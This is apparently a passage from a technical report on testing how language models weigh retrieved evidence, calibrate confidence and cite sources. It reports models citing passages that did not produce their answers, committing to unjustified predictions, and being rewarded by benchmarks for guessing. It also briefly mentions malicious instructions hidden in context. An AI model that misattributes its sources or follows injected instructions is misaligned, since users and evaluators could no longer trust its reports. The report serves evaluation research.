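Some failures do not show in the averages. In the city game, P(Sufficient) for Qwen2.5-72B fell by 12 points after a placebo and by 13 after a real clue, so it barely distinguished the two. A placebo takes no evidence away, so P(Sufficient) should stay the same after one. The 21-point fall in Qwen2.5-7B is therefore also an error, although Zhang and colleagues treat a fall after a placebo as a sign that the signal follows the evidence. It may have the same cause as the sharp drop in P(Sufficient) when they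 condensed the clues into a summary. All four models date from 2024, so the test design is more useful today than the numbers.

### Irrelevant passages

Search systems often return irrelevant passages. *NOVA* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave two small open models a passage containing the answer, either alone or with two extra passages. The models' average stated confidence rose whether the extra passages were irrelevant or on topic but unhelpful. Their confidence also separated right answers from wrong ones less well.

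Soudani, Kanoulas and Hasibi (2025), in *Why Uncertainty Estimation Methods Fall Short in RAG*, found a similar effect in two older models, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B. One of their measures is the disagreement among ten sampled answers, which is 0 if all ten mean the same thing. Adding an irrelevant document lowered the disagreement from 0.52 to 0.32 in Llama 2 and from 0.48 to 0.05 in Mistral.

Some of this apparent false certainty may come from how disagreement is measured. On questions where Llama 2 gave the same answer with and without the document, disagreement did not fall (0.26 before, 0.31 after), so the drop came from questions where the answer changed. Ten replies that the document doesn't mention the subject agree perfectly and are scored as certainty. Evaluators should exclude abstentions before calculating agreement.

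### Copies of the same report

A copy of a document adds no new evidence, but this is harder to recognise because the copy is relevant and supports an answer. Suppose two answers are equally likely and a report is right 65% of the time. One report raises the probability of the answer it supports to 0.65. Three independent reports that agree raise it to 0.86, but three copies of one report leave it at 0.65.

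Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, tested whether models count copies of a report as separate evidence, using 2,976 artificial cases for which they could calculate the correct probability exactly. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol were almost exactly right. Claude Haiku 5.5 gave three copies of a report about as much weight as 2.9 independent reports, while GPT-6 Luna stayed too close to the starting probability. The two accurate models were allowed some reasoning and the other two ran with it switched off, which may explain much of the difference. The prompts stated how the reports were related, which a model reading real news would have to work out for itself.

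Telling a model to count each source only once is a common remedy. It made Haiku more accurate when the reports were copies. But when reports from the same source were independent of each other, it made Opus and Sol less accurate, because they followed the instruction and discarded good evidence.

News outlets' names can influence a model more than the number of copies of a report. In *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026), Llama 3.2 accepted none of the claims when given one report or three copies from one outlet, but it accepted 71% when the same three copies carried the names of three outlets. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 64% of claims with one report, 76% with three copies, and 0% with three copies and a note that they had a single source. The model overcorrected, because it had accepted 64% with only one report.

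Several journal articles about one clinical trial raise a similar problem, though each may add some new detail. According to *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (2026), models give such articles too much combined weight even when they can recognise that the articles report the same trial.

### Market panels with invented numbers

Aggarwal tested whether professional-looking data makes models answer questions that nobody can answer yet. His main set has 40 questions about whether a stock will close higher in ten trading days. Half the prices rose and half fell, and all the dates are later than the models' training data. Each of twelve models could give a probability, search the web, or decline because the outcome was unpredictable. Aggarwal told the models in the prompt that a search would return nothing about the future. He counted any choice to answer as a commitment.

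| What the model saw | Commitment |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 6.5% |
| Two recent prices | 14.8% |
| A full panel of market indicators | 54.0% |
| A full panel for a different stock | 3.5% |

The indicators are statistics that traders calculate from past prices and trading volumes. The last row shows that the models detected when a panel belonged to the wrong stock.

In a second experiment, Aggarwal replaced the numbers with values for the same asset from another date and adjusted them to be consistent with one another. The same twelve models answered 24 price questions in each condition.

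| Panel | Commitment |
|---|---|
| Small panel, real numbers | 24.5% |
| Full panel, real numbers | 37.6% |
| Full panel, six indicators from another date | 38.3% |
| Full panel, every number from another date | 36.8% |

The models in the 24.5% condition saw the price, its seven-day change and two indicators, although Aggarwal sometimes describes this condition as having no panel. The table therefore shows the effect of using a larger panel instead of a smaller one. The 90% interval for the difference between the fully invented and real panels runs from −4.5 to +2.7 points, so any difference is probably small.

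Aggarwal concludes that models act on how authoritative the presentation looks, not on the information in it. The comparison doesn't quite establish this, because the models couldn't tell when the numbers came from another date. Suppose a model reads every number and answers only when the indicators point strongly in one direction. Numbers from another date will do that about as often as current ones, so the model would commit about equally often in both conditions. The commitments are still unjustified, because even the real panel can't predict the price. An evaluator could isolate the effect of appearance by filling the panel with neutral values, such as an unchanged price and indicators in the middle of their ranges.

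Aggarwal also varied the number of indicators across 16 cryptocurrency questions and seven models. Commitment rose from 0% with no indicators to 5% with two, 32% with four and 50% with seven. This is better evidence that the amount of material matters, although each extra indicator also gives a model another apparent reason to expect a rise or a fall.

The models could read the panels. In a follow-up on cryptocurrency, sports and weather, Aggarwal paired the panels with questions that the displayed data did answer, such as whether an indicator was above 42.6. The twelve models answered 859 of 864 of these questions and got one wrong. On unpredictable questions with the same panels, they committed to an answer 42.5% of the time. The weather questions are the weakest evidence in that result, because their panel included a rain forecast, and forecasts ten days ahead have some predictive value.

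### Probabilities moved less than decisions

As commitment on the stock questions rose from 6.5% to 54.0%, the average distance of the stated probabilities from 50% rose only from 4.7 to 7.7 points. An evaluator looking only at the probabilities would have seen little change. But the prompt requested a probability only if the model chose to answer, so the two averages may come from largely different questions.

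The small shift also makes the commitments look less serious. If only probabilities at least 15 points from 50% count as commitments, the commitment rate with the full panel is 7.5%. Most of the models' answers were therefore fairly close to 50%, and an answer of 53% is nearly calibrated when the outcome is close to a coin flip. The prompt also invited such answers by offering the option to give the client "your best directional probabilistic call now". The models still made predictions when they could have said that the outcome was unpredictable, but they seldom claimed to be sure.

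The models' predictions were worse than chance. With the full panel, their Brier score was 0.281, compared with 0.250 for always predicting 50%. This probably reflects the period more than the models. They agreed with one another 90% of the time and tended to expect recent trends to continue, so a few market reversals could have made nearly all of them wrong at once.

When Aggarwal told the models to classify each question before acting, they called the outcome irreducibly uncertain 90% of the time and then answered only 0.4% of those questions. The instruction cut commitment with the full panel from 54.0% to 10.2%. An instruction of the same length to be thorough and diligent cut it only to 47.6%, so most of the drop came from asking the models to judge predictability. The models could evidently make this judgment, but often didn't unless asked.

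### How far the market results generalise

The pooled rates describe almost none of the individual models. In the experiment with invented numbers, most of the effect came from three models, all from Anthropic. Going from the small real panel to the full one raised commitment from 4% to 63% for Claude Sonnet 5, from 0% to 46% for Claude Haiku 4.5, and from 0% to 13% for Claude Opus 4.8. Three other models committed 88 to 100% of the time whichever panel they were given, and two showed only a weak effect. The remaining four never committed, but three quarters of the replies from one of them were unreadable and counted as non-commitments.

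The same model behaved differently across experiments. In the follow-up, Haiku committed to an answer on none of the unpredictable questions and Opus on 86%. Evaluators therefore can't use the results to rank models by how easily a panel sways them.

The study has only one author. As described earlier, the word "will" in its follow-up questions also identifies the unpredictable ones. This affects the comparison between the two kinds of question, but not the comparison between panels, where the question stays the same. The rates also depend on the prompt. Aggarwal reports that in pilot runs the effect disappeared when the prompt mentioned that 50 meant a coin flip. The finding that more data can raise commitment is fairly secure for some models, but the 54.0% figure comes from one prompt and one set of models.

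### False passages and what the model remembers

To test how a model handles false information, researchers usually choose a question that it answers correctly from memory and add a passage supporting a different answer. How they write the passage makes a large difference. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) compares two results. In 2021, Longpre and colleagues swapped names in real passages, and models kept their remembered answer 47% of the time. In 2024, Xie and colleagues used fluent passages written to support the false answer, and models followed the passage 96% of the time. The difference probably reflects the quality of the false evidence, because a swapped name can clash with the rest of its passage, as when an article places the Eiffel Tower in Rome.

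*Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that models adopt a false answer more often when they already treat it as plausible. A test that inserts an arbitrary wrong value can therefore make a model look safer than it is. For the newborn, a false report of intestinal atresia would be a harder test than a false report of a broken arm.

Following the passage is often the right decision. A model that remembers eight US food allergens should change its answer when a current page lists nine. What the model should believe depends on how sure it was and how reliable the source is. Suppose there are only two possible answers. The model gives its remembered answer a probability of m, and a source that is right with probability r supports the other one. If the source's errors are unrelated to the model's, then

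belief in the remembered answer = m(1 − r) / (m(1 − r) + (1 − m)r).

If m is 0.90 and a source that is right 95% of the time contradicts the model's answer, belief in that answer falls to 0.32, so the model should switch. If the source is right only 70% of the time, belief falls to 0.79, so the model should keep its answer with less confidence.

A model that ignores every document would get a perfect score on a test that contains only false passages. The test also needs passages that correctly update what the model learned in training, and some indication of where each passage comes from. Outdated facts deserve particular attention, because a recent document is especially likely to be right and the model's memory wrong. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) reports that documents are least likely to alter a model's answers about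 facts that change over time or are open to dispute.

A model can also repeat an answer that a document contradicts without its uncertainty rising. Soudani and colleagues propose that uncertainty should rise in this case if the document is trustworthy, but in Llama 2 it usually fell. Their main test treated every repeated wrong answer as contradicted, even if the retrieved document didn't address it, but a version that compared each document with the answer gave similar results.

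The evaluator should use a fresh conversation, as in a full-information check, so that the model can't see its earlier answer. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (2025), a model became more confident and more resistant to contrary evidence when it saw its own earlier answer, but not when the prompt attributed that answer to another model.

### Documents that contradict each other

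When Liu and colleagues added two false passages to the one with the right answer, the models' average confidence stayed about the same, but calibration worsened more than with any other kind of addition. They argue that when a model can't tell which passage is true, it should return to the answer and confidence it had from memory. This is correct if the opposing sources are equally reliable and independent, because their effects cancel. But if a careful trial contradicts a rumour, following this rule discards useful evidence.

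Models that check facts often choose a side even when they can label the evidence as mixed. Xu (2026), in *Cherry-pick Override*, gave four models 150 claims labelled as having conflicting evidence in a fact-checking benchmark. The models could answer "supported", "refuted", "conflicting" or "not enough evidence", and the prompt told them not to pick a side when the evidence was mixed. They still picked a side on 21.3 to 48.0% of the claims. When Xu asked two of the models in a new conversation whether the evidence was two-sided, they recognised the conflict in about two thirds of the cases where they had picked a side.

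Some of these choices may be defensible. One claim in the benchmark is that face masks cause hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen. The evidence refutes this for healthy people but includes a qualification about patients with lung disease who wear N95 masks for long periods. A panel of three models answered "refuted" with an average confidence of 0.96. That confidence seems too high, but many careful readers would also reject the general claim. Nobody has measured how well human annotators agree on the "conflicting" label in particular.

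*Biomedical Evidence Conflicts* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) penalises models that don't choose a conclusion when studies conflict. Its benchmark has 3,602 questions, each with two to four research abstracts. On 780 of them, the abstracts disagree and nothing in the studies' conditions explains why. The model should choose the better-supported conclusion and mention the opposing findings as a limitation. Even when the prompt identified the conflict and stated this rule, the eight models matched the reviewers' conclusion only 4.10% to 33.85% of the time. In 69% of the failures, the model named no preferred conclusion.

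In one of these questions, some studies in rats found that the hormone ANP stimulates the release of renin, an enzyme involved in blood pressure, while others found that ANP inhibits it. The reviewers chose inhibition. A model that declined to choose would fail, although Xu would give credit for the same caution. Two domain reviewers confirmed each answer, but it can be reasonable to leave such a question open based on the abstracts alone. The stronger models also made different kinds of errors. In 42% of its failures, Gemini 3.6 Flash chose a conclusion that one of the abstracts supported but the reviewers hadn't preferred.

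The two benchmarks show why an evaluator has to decide, for each case, whether the evidence favours one side, and tell the model what to do when the evidence favours neither. Measuring the probability the model assigns to each conclusion would also help, because a model can name a preferred answer and still give it a probability of only 0.6.

### How confidence should move

Soudani and colleagues' rules cover documents that support an answer, contradict it or are irrelevant to it. The table extends these rules to the other additions discussed here. It assumes that the model can roughly estimate how reliable each source is. It applies to averages over many cases, because a single useful clue can lower confidence in the best answer.

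| Added material | How confidence should move | Sign of a fault |
|---|---|---|
| Decisive evidence | Close to 1 for the answer it establishes and close to 0 for the others | The model keeps an answer that the evidence rules out, or remains unsure |
| Partial evidence | Towards the answers it favours, by about as much as the success rate changes | The model is nearly certain before the answer can be worked out |
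| Irrelevant material, or an exact copy | No change | Confidence or commitment consistently rises or falls |
| False evidence that looks genuine | Towards the false answer, by an amount that depends on the source's reliability | The model accepts a weak source completely, or repeats a contradicted answer with undiminished confidence |
| False evidence with a visible error, such as another patient's name | Little or no change | The model uses it as if it were genuine |
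| Conflicting evidence | Towards the better-supported side, with equally reliable independent sources cancelling out | The model picks a side and is as confident as it would be without the opposing evidence |

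## Checking that the cited evidence produced the answer

Search assistants and research agents cite sources for their answers, so an evaluator can test a single passage. A source can support a claim without having led the model to make it. Suppose a model reads the newborn's whole file, answers "Hirschsprung disease" and cites the biopsy report. The report supports the diagnosis, but if the model would have given the same answer from the history alone, the report didn't produce it. A model can also misread a passage and base a claim on it that the passage doesn't support.

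*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) calls a citation correct if the document supports the statement, and faithful if the document also had a causal effect on the statement. Many other papers use "faithfulness" to mean support alone, so readers have to check what a published faithfulness score measures.

Wallat and colleagues tested Command R+, a model trained to answer with citations. They took short phrases the model had cited, such as "Emperor penguin", added them to the end of other documents and asked the questions again. The model cited the altered document in 12% of cases when the document was random, and in 57% when it was one the model had judged relevant but not cited. The model apparently chose some citations by matching words. The 57% is the share of altered documents that the model cited, not the share of its ordinary citations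 that are unfaithful, although the paper describes it as up to 57% of citations lacking faithfulness.

### Removing the cited passage

To measure a passage's effect, the evaluator records the probability of the model's answer with all the passages in the prompt. They then remove the cited passage and read the probability of the same answer again:

effect = ln p(answer | all passages) − ln p(answer | all passages except this one).

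For an answer of several tokens, ln p is the sum of the tokens' log-probabilities. Suppose the model gives the newborn's diagnosis a probability of 0.90 with the full file, 0.30 without the biopsy report and 0.85 without the X-ray. The biopsy report's effect is ln(0.90/0.30) = 1.10, and the X-ray's is ln(0.90/0.85) = 0.06. The effect depends only on the ratio of the two probabilities, so a fall from 0.03 to 0.01 would also count as 1.10.

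If the service doesn't provide probabilities, the evaluator can remove the passage, ask the question again several times, and measure how much the new answers differ from the original. *Evidence Contextualization and Counterfactual Attribution for Conversational QA over Heterogeneous Data* (Saha Roy, Foltyn and colleagues, 2024) defines a passage's contribution as one minus the average similarity between the new answers and the original.

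As in other removal tests, an effect near zero is ambiguous, because the answer may come from memory or from the remaining text.

### Editing a fact in the passage

An evaluator can edit the cited evidence and check whether the model keeps or changes its answer. For example, if the evaluator changes the biopsy report to show normal nerve cells, a model that relies on the report should drop the diagnosis.

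Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, ran this test on six open models with 800 factual questions. They chose a number, often a year, that appeared in both the answer and the passages, replaced it throughout the passages with a false one and asked again. They attributed the claim to the passages if the model gave the false number, and to memory if it gave the original. By this measure, 1.2% of claims came from memory in the smallest model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, 13.3% in Qwen2.5-14B and 15.7% in Llama-3.1-8B. In the four models with at least 3 billion parameters, 89 to 100% of the claims from memory still had a citation, about the same share as for other claims.

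The rates depend on the size of the edit. For Qwen2.5-7B, the rate was 4.6% when the date was moved by two to five years, 8.2% for 18 to 40 years, and 16.3% for 120 to 200 years. A model may have used the passage for its original answer and fallen back on memory only because the new date was absurd. In about a quarter of Qwen2.5-14B's records, the answer included the false number, the true one and an objection to the source. Abbas and colleagues count these answers as following the passage. Excluding them would raise the model's rate from 13.3% to 20%.

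Incomplete edits can also distort the result. Abbas and colleagues at first changed the passage text but not the titles, so a model could still read the right year in a title such as "2016 Summer Olympics". Leaving the titles unchanged roughly doubled the measured rates. Evaluators should also include paraphrases that preserve the meaning, because a model that changes its answer after any edit isn't responding to the facts. The agent in *Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter* (2026) passed 92.21% of its paraphrase tests.

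Removing passages and editing them can give different results. With no passages, Qwen2.5-7B still produced the number in 220 of 425 claims, so it didn't need the passages for about half of its answers. But when the passages were edited to contain a false number, it switched to that number in 191 of those 220 cases. Removal tests whether the model can answer without the passages, while editing tests whether it follows them when they conflict with its memory. Neither test shows whether the model relied on the passages or its memory for its original answer, when the two agreed.

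Programs that check whether a cited passage supports an answer can't detect that the answer came from memory if the passage happens to agree with it. Abbas and colleagues report that four such programs did no better than chance at distinguishing claims made from memory from other claims, and they attribute this to models choosing citations that agree with their answers. Their test doesn't fit that explanation, because the edited passages contradicted the answers from memory. For Qwen2.5-7B, the cited passage contained the claimed number in none of the 35 claims from memory and in 96.5% of the other cited claims. Searching the passage for the number would have separated the two groups almost perfectly, so the result mostly reflects a weakness in the checkers.

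### Removing random subsets

Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, estimate the effects of all the sources together:

1. Split the context into sources, usually sentences.
2. Create a number of versions, such as 32, leaving out each source with a probability of one half.
3. For each version, calculate the probability p of the original answer and convert it to ln(p/(1 − p)), which can take any value.
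4. Fit a linear model that predicts this value from which sources are present, with a penalty that sets most of the weights to zero. Each remaining weight is that source's score.

In an example about the weather in Antarctica, 32 versions of a 98-sentence context were enough, because only two of the sentences had much effect on the answer. The method finds whatever influenced the answer, including text that the model misread. When Cohen-Wang and colleagues hid malicious instructions in the context, ContextCite ranked them as the most influential source more than 95% of the time.

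Removing a sentence can change the meaning of the next one. If a context reads "John lives in Boston. Charlie lives in New York. He sometimes visits San Francisco", deleting the sentence about Charlie makes "he" refer to John. ContextCite can also miss a source that influences a statement through an earlier part of the answer. Once a model has written that a man was born in 1990, it can work out his age from that sentence, so ContextCite may not attribute the age to the source of the birth year.

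Abbas and colleagues tested whether ContextCite's scores could identify the claims that their editing test had labeled as coming from memory in Qwen2.5-7B. The AUROC was 0.507, which is about chance. They conclude that how much a passage contributes to an answer's probability is different from where the answer came from. But their labels are based on how the model handles a conflict, so this result doesn't show that ContextCite measures contributions badly.

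### When either of two passages is enough

Suppose passages A and B both state the answer, and the model needs only one of them.

| Passages shown | Probability of the answer | Fall in log-probability |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.90 | – |
| B only | 0.90 | 0 |
| A only | 0.90 | 0 |
| Neither | 0.05 | 2.89 |

When two cited passages state the same fact, removing either one may leave the answer unchanged, so a test that removes one passage at a time would score both as useless. If the answer depends heavily on that fact, removing both passages will show it.

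Testing random subsets of the passages gives both some credit. On the scale that ContextCite uses, the answer scores 2.20 with at least one passage and −2.94 with neither, a difference of 5.14. A linear model fitted to the four rows without the penalty gives each passage a weight of 2.57, half the difference. But the fit is poor, predicting a probability of 0.71 with one passage when the true figure is 0.90. Cohen-Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their linear assumption may fail when many sources contain the same information, and suggest checking the fit on subsets that weren't used in the fitting.

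More copies make the problem worse. With n copies, each one matters only in the subsets that omit the others, so its weight is the full effect divided by 2ⁿ⁻¹. With five copies, each gets a sixteenth of the effect, and the penalty might reduce that to zero.

The *Shapley value*, a method from game theory for dividing credit, averages a passage's effect over every order in which the passages could be added. Here, whichever passage is added first has an effect of 2.89 and the other has none, so each gets 1.45. *Quantifying Model Uniqueness in Heterogeneous AI Ecosystems* (2026) does the same calculation for two identical models and objects that each gets half the credit although either is dispensable. *Fair Document Valuation in LLM Summaries via Shapley Values* (2025) proposes the method for valuing the documents behind AI summaries and treats the low credit for repeated information as an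 advantage because it rewards original work. A low score doesn't mean that a passage is poor evidence, since another passage may contain the same information.

To test whether an answer depends on a fact, the evaluator should remove every passage that contains it. Trying every combination of passages is impractical, since even ten passages can be removed in 1,023 combinations. Saha Roy and colleagues therefore group passages with equivalent content and remove one group at a time. If the grouping misses a copy, the fact will still look unnecessary even if the answer depends on it.

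Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *One Fact, Many Places*, measured how common this problem is in long documents with charts and tables. In one benchmark, 19.5% of questions had a required fact that also appeared outside the location annotators had marked. For example, one survey report gave the same percentage of voters in two charts and two sentences. An AI model labelled the copies, and two people who checked a sample confirmed most of its labels but also found copies it had missed.

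Yuan and colleagues then took questions that each model had answered correctly and hid either the marked location or every known copy.

| Model | Questions with copies | Still right, marked location hidden | Still right, all copies hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 29 | 86.2% | 31.0% |
| InternVL3-8B | 26 | 76.9% | 30.8% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 32 | 93.8% | 53.1% |
| Qwen3-4B (text only) | 25 | 76.0% | 20.0% |

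Hiding only the marked location would have suggested that 94% of GPT-6.1 Sol's answers didn't depend on the fact. The samples are small, and the answers that remained after every known copy was removed may have come from memory, inference or copies that nobody found.

Removing every copy of a fact can show that an answer depends on it, but not which copy the model used. This matters little when judging whether a citation supports the answer, because any copy supports it equally well. Benchmarks that accept only one location mark citations to the other copies as wrong. When Yuan and colleagues gave credit for citing any copy, 11% of the pairwise rankings among 65 competitive systems reversed.

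In the opposite case, a question needs two passages together. Removing either one may then destroy the answer, so adding the two effects would overstate the pair's contribution. Jain and Vedam (2026), in *CUE-R*, removed supporting passages singly and in pairs from multi-step questions, and found that removing both did far more damage than removing either alone. Many of these passages could therefore partly make up for each other, even though the questions were written to need more than one.

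### Asking the model where its answer came from

Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *Context or Knowledge*, asked four open models whether an answer had come from the supplied document or from their own knowledge. Removing or replacing the document after the model had answered never changed the model's report. But the models store internal data as they process the question and answer. When the researchers replaced this data with data from a run with a different kind of document, every report changed to match that run.

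The models' reports therefore depend on something recorded while answering, not on a second look at the document. What was recorded may be only that a relevant document was available. When a document said "The capital of France is Paris", one model named it as the source of its answer, although the model also answered "Paris" when the document was about snow. Afendulev and colleagues don't claim that such reports are generally reliable, so an evaluator should check them against removal and editing tests.

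### Audits of search assistants and research agents

The published audits of commercial assistants discussed here measure whether cited pages support the assistants' claims. Outsiders can check this, but they usually can't edit a page and make the assistant search again to see whether its answer changes. *DeepTRACE* (2025) split answers from public systems, including Perplexity, Copilot and Gemini, into statements and used a language model to check them against their sources. Citation accuracy ranged from 40 to 80%. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) quotes higher figures from another benchmark, ranging from 78% for OpenAI's Deep Research to 94% for Claude with search. It also quotes a best score of 65% for citation quality on a third benchmark. The tasks and scoring rules differ, so these numbers can't be combined into a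 single error rate.

The automatic judges need testing too. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026) tests them by planting 19 kinds of error, such as wrong dates and reversed causes, in about 60% of the claims in its benchmark.

Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, traced citation errors inside three open research systems, each of which passes information between several agents. They compared each agent's sentences with the material that the agent had received, and looked for four faults:

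- The material doesn't support the sentence.
- The agent relied on material that had no citation.
- The agent left out the citation altogether.
- The citations cover only part of the sentence.

In Nvidia's AI-Q, 84.7% of the errors in final reports came from the orchestrator, the main agent that assembles the report. About 31% of the orchestrator's errors were unsupported claims, and the rest were citation faults. Agents that summarised one document at a time made few mistakes. Human annotators agreed with the automatic verdict on 76% of 50 sentences. Telling the orchestrator to avoid uncited information and giving it original excerpts instead of other agents' notes raised the share of claims with supporting citations by about five percentage points.

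Showing a model more of each source can also increase the share of its cited claims that the sources support. In *On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (2026), lengthening the excerpts from 400 to 1,500 characters raised that share from 0.45 to 0.58.

Testing whether a document contributed to an agent's answer requires control over the agent's searches. *Bridge Evidence* (Mukhopadhyay, Ghosh and Chatterjee, 2026) ran a small search agent on 1,000 questions, then deleted each document the agent had read and replayed the rest of the search without it. One question asked for the political party of Hawaii's sixth governor. The first useful passage named the governor, Linda Lingle, but not her party. It didn't support the final answer, but the agent needed it to know whom to search for next. A good citation for the answer would be the later passage that names her party, so a useful list of citations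 can omit a document the agent needed to reach the answer.

Across 23,322 deletions, 35.7% of the documents were useful to the search but didn't help a model that was given only the document and the question. That figure is probably too high. On average, deleting a document slightly improved the final answer, which suggests that many deletions merely sent an unstable search in another direction. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues also point out that only 3.3% of documents helped a model that read them alone, so nearly every document that affected the search had to be counted in the 35.7%.

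### When causal use matters

A user who can open and read the source may need to know only that it supports the answer, not that it produced the answer. If a model remembers a court ruling and then finds the judgment that confirms it, the judgment is still good authority. Abbas and colleagues argue that a passage can't confirm a claim it didn't produce, even if the two agree. That seems too strong, because a biopsy result is equally good evidence whether the doctor suspected the disease before or after reading it.

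Their concern is justified when the available sources disagree. Suppose three trials found that a drug doesn't work and one found that it does. A model that learned in training to call the drug effective could cite only the favourable trial, and every sentence of its answer would pass a support check. *Search Shapes Conclusions* (2026) addresses a related problem in research agents by estimating which conclusion the whole pool of candidate documents supports, including documents the agent didn't read. Users need this kind of check in addition to a support check when they can't see what the agent passed over.

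An evaluator who wants to predict how a model will behave on new cases needs to test whether the cited evidence produced the answer. A model could correctly answer that the United States requires labels for nine food allergens, cite the current page and still be answering from memory. It would then keep answering nine after a tenth was added to the page. Training can encourage models to answer from memory. In *MedAgent-R1* (2026), a medical agent trained only to give correct final answers lost 5.18 points of accuracy when irrelevant text replaced the evidence it had retrieved, while a version trained to use its evidence faithfully lost 16.62 points. A larger loss is not always better, since a model that relies on whatever it retrieves would also do badly with irrelevant text.

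It would be too strict to reject every answer that a model could have reached without its cited source, because a good doctor might rightly suspect Hirschsprung disease before the biopsy. To predict behaviour, we need to know whether the diagnosis would change if the biopsy contradicted it.

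## Testing answers that come from memory

When a user asks a question without supplying any documents, the evaluator has no passage to delete or edit. The model's evidence is its training text, which most developers don't publish. Even when they do, nobody can reliably remove one fact from a trained model and ask the question again, and retraining a large model for each test question would cost far too much. Evaluators instead compare the model's answers about facts that appeared often in its training text with its answers about facts that appeared rarely or never, or look inside the model for signs of what it has learned.

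### Facts that appear only once

In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) consider arbitrary facts, which nobody could work out from other facts. One of their examples is where Alexa Wilkins ate a tuna sandwich last Tuesday. Birthdays are similar, because nobody could work out a person's birthday from other people's birthdays.

Suppose the training data contain 100 million statements of somebody's birthday, and 20 million of them concern people whose birthday appears nowhere else. If we delete one of the 100 million at random, there is a 20% chance that the remaining data don't give that person's birthday. A new birthday question drawn from the same source is like the deleted statement, so about 20% of new questions will concern birthdays the model has never seen. Alan Turing devised this estimate, and I. J. Good published it in 1953. If the model names a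 date for each unseen birthday, it will be right about once in 365 tries, so its overall error rate will be close to 20%.

The share of birthdays that appear only once in the training data indicates how many birthdays are missing from it. The model may still get the once-seen birthdays right, since it may have memorised them.

Kalai and colleagues prove a lower bound that holds with at least 99% probability:

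error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ,

where s is the share of training statements whose fact appears only once, E is the number of possible wrong answers (364 for a birthday), N is the number of training statements, and δ is the model's miscalibration. In the example, this gives 0.200 − 0.005 − 0.015 − δ, or 0.180 − δ. They also show that a calibrated model with an error rate of about 20.1% or less is possible, so the bound is nearly as high as it could be. For smaller datasets it is much weaker. With one million statements and the same 20%, it falls below 8%.

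They argue more broadly that writing true statements is at least as hard as recognising them. Any language model can be used as a classifier that labels a statement valid if the model gives it more than a certain probability. Apart from small corrections like those above, the model's error rate is at least twice the classifier's. Nothing in the training data separates true from false birthdays for an unseen person, so the classifier must do badly on such birthdays, and so must the model.

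The theorem measures calibration by δ, which compares the share of the model's own output to which it assigns high probability with the share of real text to which it does. A model that output "I don't know" about every unseen person would avoid the errors, but it would do so more often than the training text does, which makes δ large. The theorem therefore doesn't imply that a model must invent answers to have well-calibrated confidence in the sense used elsewhere in this report, because the model could give a date with a confidence of 1/365 or abstain.

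### What the argument assumes, and what later training can change

The proof assumes that the correct answers are random and unrelated to one another, that each can be written in only one way, that the training data contain no errors, and that users ask about the same mix of people as appears in the training data. Kalai and colleagues expect more errors if any of the last three assumptions fails. If the answers are related, there could be fewer errors, because a model might infer a birthday from a mention of someone's star sign.

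The argument also doesn't cover arithmetic, which follows rules, or facts that appear many times. Kalai and Vempala point out that even an uncited academic paper tends to appear on several web pages. Invented references must then have another cause, such as a model's limited capacity to store titles.

The bound applies to a base model, which has only learned to predict text. Post-training, which shapes how the model responds to users, can lower the error rate by teaching it to abstain. Kalai and colleagues describe a program that answers a fixed list of questions from a database, does sums with a calculator and otherwise says "I don't know". This program never errs, but its output doesn't resemble ordinary text. *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) reports that deliberately concentrating a model's probability on well-learned facts made it less calibrated and reduced its hallucinations.

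Kalai and colleagues attribute the remaining guesses to right-or-wrong marking, which gives even a 1-in-365 guess at a birthday a better average score than abstaining. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, could give partial credit, but under its rubric an admission of ignorance may still score lower than a fair answer with invented details. Kalai and colleagues want existing benchmarks to penalise errors and state this in their instructions, because a few extra hallucination tests would not outweigh all the others that reward guessing.

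The incentive is clear, but its size is not. Measuring it would require training otherwise identical models under different grading rules.

### Counting mentions in open training data

A few developers publish their models' training text, so researchers can count how often something appears in it. Ye, Kim and colleagues (2026) did this in *LUMOS* for OLMo 2, a family of open models. They searched the text for names and wrote four-option questions about names that appear often and names that appear exactly once. They added questions about events after the model's release. The table shows results for the largest version, which has 32 billion parameters.

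| Subject of the question | Right answers | Agreement among repeated answers | Correct judgments of its own answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequently mentioned name | 92.2% | 97.0% | 92.3% |
| Name seen once | 68.2% | 82.5% | 67.0% |
| Later event, RealTime QA | 43.6% | 78.7% | 54.8% |
| Later event, Wikipedia | 43.8% | 79.8% | 53.5% |

If we read agreement as confidence, the model was overconfident by 5 points on frequent names, 14 on names seen once and about 35 on later events. Some of the gap on later events comes from how Ye and colleagues chose the questions. To exclude anything the models might already have known, they kept only questions that three sizes of OLMo 2 had answered wrongly in all 11 open-ended attempts, which lowers the accuracy. Without the filter, accuracy was still lower on later events than on material from training, though the size of the difference varied.

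Ye and colleagues conclude that OLMo 2 judges its own answers reliably on material from training but no better than chance on later events. The scores in the table may have a simpler explanation. If OLMo 2 had called all its answers correct, its judgments would have been right 92.2% of the time for frequent names and 68.2% for names seen once, because that is how often it answered correctly. Its actual judgments were right 92.3% and 67.0% of the time. On later events, calling every answer wrong would have scored about 56%, which is better than OLMo 2 did. These figures give little sign of self-knowledge in either case. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that they did not account for the balance of right and wrong answers.

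They also trained a classifier on the activations of the smallest version, which has 7 billion parameters. For names seen once, the classifier scored 84% at telling right answers from wrong ones, while the model answered 54% correctly. They infer that the model stores rare facts it fails to express. But the classifier predicts whether an answer is right, not what the right answer is, so it might succeed by detecting that the model is guessing.

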